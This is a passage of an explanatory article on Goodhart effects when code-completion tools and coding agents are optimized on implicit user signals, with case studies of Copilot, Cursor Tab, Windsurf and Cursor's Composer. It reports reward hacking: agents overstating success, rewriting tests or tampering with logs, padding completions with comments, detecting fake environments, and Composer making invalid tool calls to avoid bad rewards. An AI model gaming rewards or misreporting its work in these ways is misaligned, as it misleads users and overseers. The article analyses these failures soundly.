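# Goodhart Effects When AI Agents Are Optimized on Implicit User Signals

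## Implicit user signals and why a measure weakens once it is a target

An implicit user signal is behavior that a company treats as evidence of satisfaction although the user gave no rating. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or an emoji reaction. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a browser. People who work with them constantly produce implicit signals when they accept an edit, let a run continue, stop replying or close the window.

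Companies use implicit user signals to train agents, choose which version to release, and set targets for products and staff. In each case, a person or a training process works to raise the signal, which can rise without any increase in the usefulness it was meant to indicate. This problem is commonly called Goodhart's law. Its severity varies widely, and optimizing on user signals has also made products better. Some mathematical work and a few careful experiments have examined how far this optimization helps before the signal starts to mislead.

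### The traces of one coding session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent edits two files. The developer accepts the first edit and, a minute later, undoes the second. She asks for another attempt, interrupts the agent when it starts to rewrite a configuration file, accepts the next edit and closes the editor. The product's telemetry, its automatic record of what the user and the agent did, now contains five kinds of signal, each of which can be interpreted in more than one way.

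| Trace | What a company might infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The edit was right | She accepted it only to run the tests |
| Undo | The edit was wrong | She wanted to compare the code before and after |
| Interrupt | The agent had gone astray | She noticed that her own request was unclear |
| Follow-up message | The first attempt failed | The first attempt was good enough to build on |
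| Exit | The task is done | She gave up and will fix the function by hand |

The exit is the hardest to interpret. If she gave up quietly, the session was a silent failure, meaning a failed session in which the user does nothing that the telemetry records as negative. An agent can make such sessions more common through overstated success, which means reporting that a task is done, or done well, when it is not. If the agent had reported that all the date tests passed when it had not run them, she might have accepted the edit and left, and the record would have looked the same as that of a good session. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the general problem as compression, in which a simple score gives the same number to behaviors of very different worth.

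A trace from a single session is weak evidence. Averages over millions of sessions are much better, since many of the odd explanations for individual traces cancel out. A company may reasonably use the acceptance rate (accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown) as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for usefulness. However, averaging does not remove errors that lean the same way in every session.

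### Training, choosing and setting targets

The most direct way to optimize a signal is to train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and the training process assigns each action a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to increase it. Researchers call this model the policy because it acts as a rule for what to do in each situation. The reward can come directly from telemetry, such as +1 for an accepted edit and -1 for an undone one. Developers can also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the feedback a response would get, and use its predictions as the reward. The training process can then score responses that no user has seen.

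It also matters which version of the model produced the data. On-policy data come from the version being trained. Data from older versions reflect users' reactions to behavior the model may no longer show. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, turns users' responses to its coding agent Composer into rewards. Cursor can ship a new version about every five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so.

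A company can also use the signal only to choose between finished versions, without training on it. The usual tool is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares what they do. Cursor ran one on Composer, comparing, among other things, how often the agent's edits stayed in the code and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. The test doesn't change the model, but a company that tries forty versions and keeps the one with the best numbers has still optimized for those numbers.

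When a manager asks a team to raise the acceptance rate by the end of the quarter, people do the optimizing. They may improve the agent, but they can also change things outside the model, such as which suggestions the product displays, where the undo button is, or what counts as an acceptance.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about such pressure is older than AI. *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 essay by the economist Charles Goodhart (1984), describes the troublesome experience of operating the approach to managing money that the British monetary authorities adopted in 1971. Goodhart observed more generally that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it, and the more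 it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases was an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews.

The most commonly quoted wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, which dealt with the auditing of British universities. This wording overstates the evidence, because a measure that becomes a target may lose a little of its accuracy or all of it, depending on what breaks its link to what it is meant to track.

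A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens its link to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this effect. The examples below are invented.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a company tries twenty versions of an agent's instructions for a week each and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate. The winner is probably better than average, but it probably also got lucky because its users happened to bring easy tasks that week. Its acceptance rate then drops the next month.

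In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes the system to a region where the old pattern no longer holds. For example, most runs of an agent might last two to ten minutes, and users might interrupt the shorter runs less because the agent has usually understood the task in those. Training that penalizes every interruption may then produce an agent that stops after ten seconds, before anyone interrupts it, but has done almost nothing. The original data contained no ten-second runs, so the developers could not have foreseen this from it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, likens this to extrapolation and adds that the change tends to be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

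Sometimes the proxy and the goal move together only because one causes the other, and changing the proxy directly bypasses the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *causal* Goodhart. For example, bad edits lead developers to press undo. If the product team moves the undo button into a submenu, undos fall by half but the edits are as bad as before. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a useful test. The problem appears when someone acts to produce a good score, but not when they only select existing cases that have one.

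*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, an online store ranks outside vendors' agents by the share of sessions without an undo. One vendor notices and has its agent publish each edit to the shared code base immediately, after which the undo button no longer works on it. The vendor rises in the ranking, and the measure now favors the agents whose mistakes are hardest to reverse.

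These mechanisms often occur together, and they call for different responses. More data help against noise and do nothing about a hidden undo button.

### How much of a selected gain is noise

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let V be the true value of a version of an agent, N the noise in the measurement, and P = V + N its proxy score. Assume that V and N are independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve) with mean zero. If a version scores p, what is its expected true value?

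Write V as kP + R, where R is whatever remains, and choose the number k so that R has no correlation with P. Since V and N are independent, the covariance of V and P is just Var(V), the variance of V, while the variance of P is Var(V) + Var(N). The condition on k therefore reads

Var(V) − k × [Var(V) + Var(N)] = 0, so k = Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(N)].

With normal variables, zero correlation implies independence. Knowing P then gives no information about R, whose average is zero, and what remains is

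E[V | P = p] = p × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(N)].

If value and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, and half of any selected gain is noise. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of ten candidates will on average score about 2.2 and be worth about 1.1, while the best of a hundred will score about 3.5 and be worth about 1.8. With more candidates, the score overstates the chosen candidate's value by more, but that value also rises. For this reason, *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional kind the most benign of the four and advises picking the highest score anyway when noise is the only problem.

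*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to calling this shortfall a Goodhart effect, because no choice could have avoided the error, while Goodhart's law seems to be about things going unexpectedly wrong. That is a fair objection to the name, but the shortfall still matters to anyone who reads a company's report of gains in the signal it selected on, because the reported gain is too high even if everyone was honest. Readers who know the variances can correct the reported gain by multiplying it by the fraction above. Another option is to check the gain against a held-out signal, meaning one that was not used in training or release decisions. Its errors must be independent of the errors in the first signal, or it will share the same bias.

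The mild result depends on its assumptions, two of which fit user signals poorly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the same sum of value and error when the error is not normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough, with a thicker tail than the value has, a higher proxy score goes with a lower value among the top scores. A logging bug that counts every automatic save as an acceptance would cause this type of error. Most versions would have small errors, and the version with the bug would rank first.

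Independence is the more doubtful assumption. An agent that overstates its success raises the acceptance rate and lowers the value of its work, so N rises while V falls. If their covariance is c, the steps above give the fraction [Var(V) + c] / [Var(V) + Var(N) + 2c]. It turns negative when c drops below −Var(V), which can happen only when the noise varies more than the value. In that case, choosing a higher score means choosing a worse agent. This is more likely in training than in choosing between a few finished versions, because training can create the behavior that produces the error.

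### The rise and fall of true reward

Evidence of this effect in language models was largely anecdotal until Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

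They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the language model writes n responses and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score, which resembles choosing between finished versions. The other way was reinforcement learning. For both they tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward R followed

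R(d) = d × (α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Early on the α term dominates, and proxy and gold reward rise together. Later the β term takes over, and gold reward falls while proxy reward continues to climb. In the best-of-n formula the peak lies at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

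Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the achievable gold reward, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting point, had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward, because under the formula for E[V | P = p] the expected value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the language model moves to responses unlike any the proxy learned from.

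The experiment's main limitation for user signals is that it has only one gap, between the proxy and the gold model's labels. A company that trains on acceptance has two, because its reward model may mispredict acceptance and acceptance may not reflect value. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times during optimization adds βd log k to the final gold reward, if the constants hold steady. Steadily collecting new user reactions should help with the first gap in the same way, but it cannot close the second, because the new labels still record acceptance.

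Later work has largely confirmed the rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It also cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously where the reward is uncertain, reduces the decline.

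Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed rewards, the true gain cannot exceed a multiple of √min(K, log M), where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Intuitively, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws improves very slowly as M grows. By the formula alone, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%. In the experiments, the peak gold reward tracked √log M closely. The pattern held, though with a looser fit, when noise changed a third of the labels, which is encouraging for anyone working with clicks and undos. The researchers recommend increasing the allowed KL divergence only in proportion to log M, because beyond that point the data no longer support the optimization. Their experiments, like the 2022 one, used a model in place of a human.

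In 2022, Gao and colleagues left adversarial effects aside because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that the curves might break down once models could. That assumption is now outdated. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them or tamper with logs. These are cases of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not achieve what its designers meant it to measure. For agents this capable, a smooth curve fitted under low optimization pressure is a poor guide to what happens when the pressure is high.

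### Why use real users' signals at all

Alternatives to implicit signals, such as paid ratings, have errors of their own. *MusicRL*, a paper on a model that generates music from text, points out that raters come from a different population than the people who use the product, which matters a lot for taste in music. Preferences collected from users narrow that gap, and there are far more of them. Similarly, a rater paid by the hour to grade a code change doesn't have to work with the code afterwards.

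The other alternative is simulation. Developers usually train coding agents in artificial environments, and Jackson and colleagues grant that this has worked very well, since a computer is easy to imitate. The person directing the agent is much harder to imitate, and a model of that person introduces its own errors. In Sequoia Capital's recorded conversation *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then try tricks to get a better reward there.

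Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model just gets a higher score, whereas a developer with work to finish will complain, and Cursor can treat the complaint as a bug report. They maintain this even though Composer found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. The argument depends on that condition. It is strongest where a user notices a problem quickly and reacts in a way the telemetry records, and weak for silent failures, where there is no complaint to learn from.

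The last attraction of implicit signals is their scale, which perhaps matters most in practice. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Users accept or reject its suggestions as they type, and collecting that many judgments from paid raters would be too expensive.

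## Code completion trained and filtered for acceptance

Cursor's Tab is an inline completion tool, which is simpler than a coding agent. Often when a programmer pauses while typing, such a tool sends the code around her cursor to a language model, and the editor shows the model's continuation in gray, called ghost text. She can accept it by pressing Tab, or dismiss it by pressing Escape or continuing to type.

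Code completion is a good case for studying how companies optimize for acceptance, because users react to almost every suggestion within seconds. Several companies have also published enough figures for outsiders to check how much benefit a higher acceptance rate brought.

### How typing on becomes a rejection

A model trained on logs of user behavior learns to avoid whatever was logged as a rejection, and definitions of rejection vary. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) analyzed telemetry from the completion tool GitHub Copilot and counted continued typing as a rejection. JetBrains, which makes code editors, trains its filters on both ignored and dismissed suggestions. Its "cancel rate", however, counts only acts such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor, because these are more likely to indicate frustration, as de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026)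 explain in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) logged a rejection when a developer asked for another suggestion or did nothing for 30 seconds.

Continuing to type past a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion was bad. The programmer may have used the idea in her own way, or she may never have looked at it. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each moment as one of twelve states. Adding these labels to a model that predicted acceptance from telemetry alone raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. Much of what determines acceptance is therefore the programmer's state of mind, which the telemetry doesn't capture.

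Acceptance is ambiguous too, since programmers often accept code and put off checking it. Companies still had a reason to choose it, because in a 2022 study of Copilot users that De Moor and colleagues cite, the acceptance rate correlated strongly with how productive people felt.

### What a suggestion costs and what it saves

Mozannar and colleagues began with the quantity they actually wanted, the time a suggestion saves. Let *p* be the chance that the programmer accepts it. If the tool shows the suggestion, she spends time reading it. She then either accepts and edits it, or rejects it and writes the code herself. She may also have to wait for it to appear. The utility of showing the suggestion is therefore

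utility = write − [read + p × edit + (1 − p) × write] − wait.

This assumes that a rejected suggestion neither helps nor hinders the writing that follows. The formula then simplifies to p × (write − edit) − read − wait, and the tool should show the suggestion only if

p > (read + wait) / (write − edit).

Suppose a programmer would need ten seconds to write a line herself, or two seconds to read the tool's suggestion and two more to tidy it up if she accepts it, and the suggestion appears without delay. The tool should show it if the chance of acceptance is above 2/(10 − 2), or 25%. For a function that would take two minutes to write, the cutoff could be far lower.

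The researchers could not estimate most of these times well. The best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variance, and they considered editing and writing time even harder to estimate. Instead, they estimated *p* from telemetry and compared it with a fixed cutoff. Because *p* does not measure time saved, this rule treats a one-line suggestion and a twenty-line suggestion with the same chance of acceptance alike, although the longer one may save much more time.

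### Hiding half the suggestions

The data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft who wrote Python with Copilot over two weeks. Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions, and they accepted about a fifth.

The acceptance predictor is a set of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include the surrounding code, the programmer's last five actions, the length of the suggestion and Copilot's confidence in it. For programmers who were not in its training data, it was right 81.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 78.9% it would have scored by always predicting a rejection. A more informative test gives the predictor one accepted and one rejected suggestion. It ranked the accepted one higher 78% of the time, and 63% of the time when its inputs left out the suggestions themselves.

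The hiding rule has two stages. The first model uses only the code and the session. If its prediction is confident enough, the tool decides without generating a suggestion, which saves computation. Otherwise, Copilot generates one, and a second model decides whether to display it. The researchers set the cutoffs to hide as many suggestions as possible, provided that programmers would have rejected more than a chosen share of the hidden ones.

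In a replay of past sessions, one setting hid 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and avoided generating 12.9%. A more aggressive setting, which made no attempt to save computing, hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. For every 100 suggestions, the aggressive setting therefore hid about 48 that programmers had rejected and about 5 that they had accepted.

| | No filter | With filter |
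|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 47.1 |
| Accepted | 22.5 | 17.9 |
| Rejected | 77.5 | 29.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 38.0% |

Programmers had accepted 8.7% of the 52.9 hidden suggestions, or about 4.6. Hiding all 52.9 raises the acceptance rate by more than 15 percentage points but cuts the number of acceptances by a fifth. The paper gives an acceptance rate of 45.6%, which Mozannar and colleagues expect to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts 4.6% of the acceptances, but the filter removes 4.6 of the 22.5 acceptances.

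The programmer may well still be better off with the filter. She loses 4.6 useful suggestions and avoids about 48 useless ones, so the filter saves her time as long as a useful suggestion saves less than about ten times the time it takes to read a useless one. In the ten-second example above, an accepted line saves six seconds and a rejected one wastes two, so the filter clearly saves her time. For long functions it might not. The acceptance rate does not show whether hiding suggestions was worth it, because the rate rises whenever the hidden suggestions would have been accepted less often than average.

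Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a concern about their own measure and call for a study of whether such a filter makes programmers more productive. GitHub had already put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot by then.

### Filters in live use

JetBrains has since tested such a filter on real users, measuring both the acceptance rate and the ratio of completed code, which is the share of a user's code that came from completion. In A/B tests in three programming languages, de Moor and colleagues found that the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48%, while the ratio of completed code fell by 10 to 14%. Each group had only 62 to 151 users, and none of the falls in this ratio was statistically significant.

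A larger test, with about 3,500 users, compared versions with and without a model that decides whether to request a suggestion. With the model, the acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%, and this time both changes were significant. Cancellations fell by 4.5%. The trade-off in the replayed Copilot data therefore also appears in live use, though it is small when the filter is light.

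Live use also differs from a replay because users typed differently when the tool interrupted them less, which created more occasions for a suggestion. The model blocked around 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. Filtering also removes data needed to train the next filter, since users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see. JetBrains therefore has to switch its filters off to collect fair training data for new ones.

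The most striking published gain is also the hardest to interpret. Al Awad and colleagues built a filter that predicts acceptance from editor telemetry, such as typing speed, file navigation and error counts, without using the code or the prompt. The most influential input was how often the developer had accepted recent suggestions. After they turned the filter on, it suppressed 35% of requests and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Hiding that many suggestions could have raised the rate to about 28% at most, even if the filter never hid a suggestion developers would have accepted. The rest of the gain must have another source, because developers accepted 427 suggestions from 2,319 requests before the change and 486 from 2,190 afterwards, and hiding suggestions cannot by itself add acceptances. Fewer interruptions may have made developers more receptive, but they may also have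 become used to the tool or had easier tasks. The study compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine developers used the tool regularly.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% cutoff

Copilot already had a simple filter in 2022, when the programmer Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered its code. The filter computed a score from eleven inputs and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted to train the completion model itself to make no suggestion when it had no useful one, instead of using a separate filter.

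Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with three rewards: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive exactly when p, the probability that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward shows suggestions only above that cutoff. Rewards of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one would set the cutoff at any other value *t*. Choosing 25% means judging that a rejected suggestion does a third as much harm as an accepted one does good.

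Cursor trains Tab with a method called policy gradient. The model's output is partly random, so it tries different suggestions in similar situations. For each output, training calculates which small changes to the model's internal numbers would have made that output more likely. It makes those changes if the reward was positive and the opposite changes if it was negative, by an amount that depends on the size of the reward. Rejected suggestions become less likely, and since the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, showing nothing becomes more likely in those situations. The calculation is correct on average only for outputs of the current model, which is why Cursor needs on-policy data. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deliver a new version of Tab to users and collect their reactions.

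This reward is a better target than the acceptance rate. Suppose the rate is 40% and the model has a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance. Showing it would lower the rate, but its expected reward is 0.05, so a model trained on this reward shows it. A model trained on the rate alone would show fewer and fewer suggestions, until it showed only those almost certain to be accepted.

The illustration gives every accepted suggestion the same reward, whatever its length. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code. The post does not give that formula, but *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024), a paper from Meta, proposes one for ordinary text. An accepted suggestion of L characters earns (1 − α)L − β, and an ignored one earns −αL − β, where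 α is the effort of reading one character and β is the fixed effort of glancing at the suggestion, both relative to the time it takes to type a character. By the same steps as before, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance, p, exceeds α + β/L. With the paper's default values, the cutoff is about 19% for one character and 10% for five, so longer suggestions can be shown at a lower chance of acceptance, as the utility formula requires.

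### The same number of acceptances

Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of typing.

GitHub published similar figures in November 2025 for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code as well as additions. The last column below is the product of the other two, assuming GitHub counts acceptances per suggestion shown.

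| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate, but it was the only one after which developers accepted many more suggestions. Part of the November model's measured lead is probably luck, due to the kind of selection noise calculated earlier. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer, found none good enough to replace the May model, and released the next one that was.

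The other releases distracted users less. If Tab's acceptance rate had started at 30%, an illustrative figure, rejections would have dropped from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. GitHub made its May model suggest code less often because developers had complained of too many suggestions, and developers then hid suggestions from the screen 20% less often.

It is hard to say how much programmers gain from seeing fewer wrong suggestions. When Chitnis and colleagues timed nine people typing sentences, a wrong suggestion slowed them by about 50 milliseconds and a matching one by about 10. At that rate, avoiding 21 wrong suggestions saves about one second. The delay is presumably longer for programmers, because code takes longer to read than a word and a suggestion can interrupt their thinking for longer than it takes to read. Time may also be the wrong measure. The same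 paper cites earlier work in which suggestions slowed people's typing, but people often preferred to have them because they found the work less tiring.

### The pull toward short suggestions

Another weakness of counting acceptances is that it favors short suggestions, which are easier to get right. Suppose each line of a suggestion has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the others. She accepts a single line 90% of the time but a complete seven-line function only 48% of the time. The function still yields more accepted lines per suggestion on average, 3.3 compared with 0.9. But a tool that maximizes the acceptance rate would offer the function one line at a time, so she would have to read and press Tab seven times.

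Mozannar and colleagues tested whether an acceptance predictor has this bias. They used HumanEval, a standard test set of 164 Python problems, each with a description and a correct solution, typically seven lines long. They cut each solution off at every possible point, producing candidates ranging from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the full text. They then checked which candidate the predictor scored highest, which is best-of-n sampling with predicted acceptance as the reward. Ideally, the full solution would score highest.

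When the predictor was given the description plus one to three lines of the solution, the winning suggestion for more than 60 of the 164 problems fell within the first fifth of the remaining code. For at least 40 problems it was just the first token, which would save a programmer almost nothing.

The evidence is only suggestive. When the predictor was given only the description, the winners were spread almost evenly over all lengths, although the argument about short suggestions should apply there too. The predictor was also trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected to show, which may already have been short, and it used a numerical summary of the text instead of a fine-tuned language model. Shorter suggestions are also not always more likely to be accepted. In data from the 21-programmer study, the suggestions with the lowest predicted chances of acceptance included single characters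 such as a closing bracket, perhaps because people did not notice them.

GitHub's experience with Copilot supports the worry more directly. *The road to better completions*, a company post from October 2025, explains that GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. The company later realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, and developers complained that the result did not meet their needs. GitHub therefore added other measures, chiefly accepted-and-retained characters, which count how much suggested text developers accept and then keep. This measure gives credit for length but not for code that is accepted and soon deleted. The new model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, a more convincing result than a rise in either alone.

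An early version of the model that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning produced overly long completions padded with comments, which are notes in code that the computer ignores. GitHub describes this as reward hacking. The training rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the padding did not come directly from counting the characters users retained. That count would also have been a poor defense, because a harmless comment does not break the program, and if a developer leaves it in place, all its characters count as retained. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments, which addresses this hack, but the retained-character measure still generally favors longer completions.

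### Completion models in 2026

Developers of completion models now openly discuss the weakness of the acceptance rate. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about the completion model in its Windsurf editor, points out that anyone can raise the rate by requiring more confidence and predicting less often. Taken to the extreme, this would produce a "Captain Obvious" model that makes one prediction an hour. Cognition instead held the frequency of predictions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of code that users accept, including deletions. The new model's acceptance rate was unchanged, but its predictions contained 54% more characters on average. This is nearly the opposite of the Cursor result, where the rate rose but the number of acceptances did not change.

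Cognition also ran into a reward hack. Developers usually train code models to produce programs that run, but code is often broken while someone is typing it. When a user had just typed *def*, which begins a function in Python, the model in training would propose an edit that made the file runnable again, even though the user was obviously about to write the function. Cognition says this case is easy to correct and that a thousand similar ones turn up elsewhere.

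In interviews, some Windsurf users called a model too aggressive and others called the same model not bold enough. Cognition responded with a setting that lets each user choose how aggressive the suggestions are. Copilot added a similar setting in October 2026, which Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) describe in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*. The utility formula predicts such disagreement, because reading and writing times differ between people and tasks. The settings also make average acceptance rates harder to compare. The average can now rise just because more users have asked for fewer suggestions.

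Copilot's latest model replaces three older ones, which handled completions, nearby edits and distant edits. *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026), by Microsoft's VS Code team, reports that the share of suggestions shown as ghost text fell while measured user satisfaction rose. Ghost text is the less intrusive format, so a team might have tried to maximize that share and discarded the better model.

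Copilot's developers also rely less on user reactions in training than Cursor does. For next edit suggestions, GitHub takes the reward from a grader, a large reasoning model with written criteria that staff revise whenever they find new kinds of unhelpful edits. GitHub uses acceptance and hide rates later, in A/B tests to choose which candidate to release. VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026), published on December 1, also lists a grader and online A/B tests for the new model. Using acceptance to help choose among finished models puts much less optimization pressure on it than updating the model on users' reactions several times a day, as Cursor does with Tab.

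## Cursor's Composer, a coding agent retrained on live user reactions

Users react to each suggestion from a completion model within seconds. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, may read a dozen files, run commands and make several edits before the user responds, and the response may be a complaint, a new request or silence. Cursor still trains Composer on these reactions, using a method that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 and call real-time RL (reinforcement learning). They also described two reward hacks that Composer learned.

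### The five-hour loop

Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Cursor serves it to people who use Auto, the setting that picks a model for them. The editor records what they do, and Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. The training process uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests that includes CursorBench, the company's own collection of coding tasks. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new version and the next cycle begins. The cycles can be quick because most sessions are short and users react within an hour of an edit.

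Cursor trains Composer on live user reactions only after the model has learned to reason and use tools in simulated coding environments. Federico Cassano of Cursor explains in Sequoia Capital's recorded conversation that a poor model would attract no users and therefore no feedback. Simulation also gives a clearer training signal. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplies part of the infrastructure, notes that a simulator can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A live user's request gets only one attempt, and if the user is unhappy, that attempt can't show whether the agent did badly or the task was hard. Cursor therefore needs very large batches of sessions to average out differences in task difficulty.

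The tests before release guard against sudden failure, but they are weaker against slow drift if each version only has to match the one before it. If every update lowered the share of requests on which the agent edits code by 1%, no single comparison would look alarming, but with an update every five hours the share would fall by 29% in a week.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported three changes.

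| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Random assignment makes it unlikely that one version had easier users, though Cursor gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. It is harder to tell whether these measures are independent of the reward, because Cursor does not say. Cassano says only that live training uses signs that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced. Jackson and colleagues add that part of the reward comes from the agent's edits.

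Another Cursor post casts doubt on whether the A/B test is independent of the training reward. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how the company evaluates changes to its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and the editor. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's code changes that remain in the codebase after a fixed time. Another uses a language model to judge from the user's reply to the agent's first output whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests satisfaction, and pasting in an error report suggests the opposite. These measures closely resemble the first two rows of the table. If Cursor also builds the live reward from such records, the A/B test shows that training raised what it was meant to raise. That result is useful because training can fail to do even that, but it doesn't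 check the model against a held-out signal.

Another weakness of the first measure, shared by the acceptance rate, is that it can rise when the agent makes fewer edits, because it is a share of the edits made. Suppose that of 100 requests, 60 lead to easy edits that persist 90% of the time and 40 lead to risky edits that persist half the time. Overall, 74% of the edits persist. If the agent asks a question instead of making seven of the risky edits, an average of 70.5 out of 93 edits persist, or about 76%. That is a relative gain of 2.4%, slightly more than Cursor reported, even though fewer edits persist.

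When the agent asks a question instead of making a bad edit, the user also tends to answer rather than complain, and the question usually takes less time than an edit. An agent could therefore improve all three numbers just by asking more questions. Cursor's table omits how often each version edited code, which would show whether this happened.

### Broken tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool, such as the file reader, and give it instructions. If a call is invalid, the tool only returns an error. Cursor originally removed examples with invalid calls from its training data, which looks like ordinary data cleaning. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

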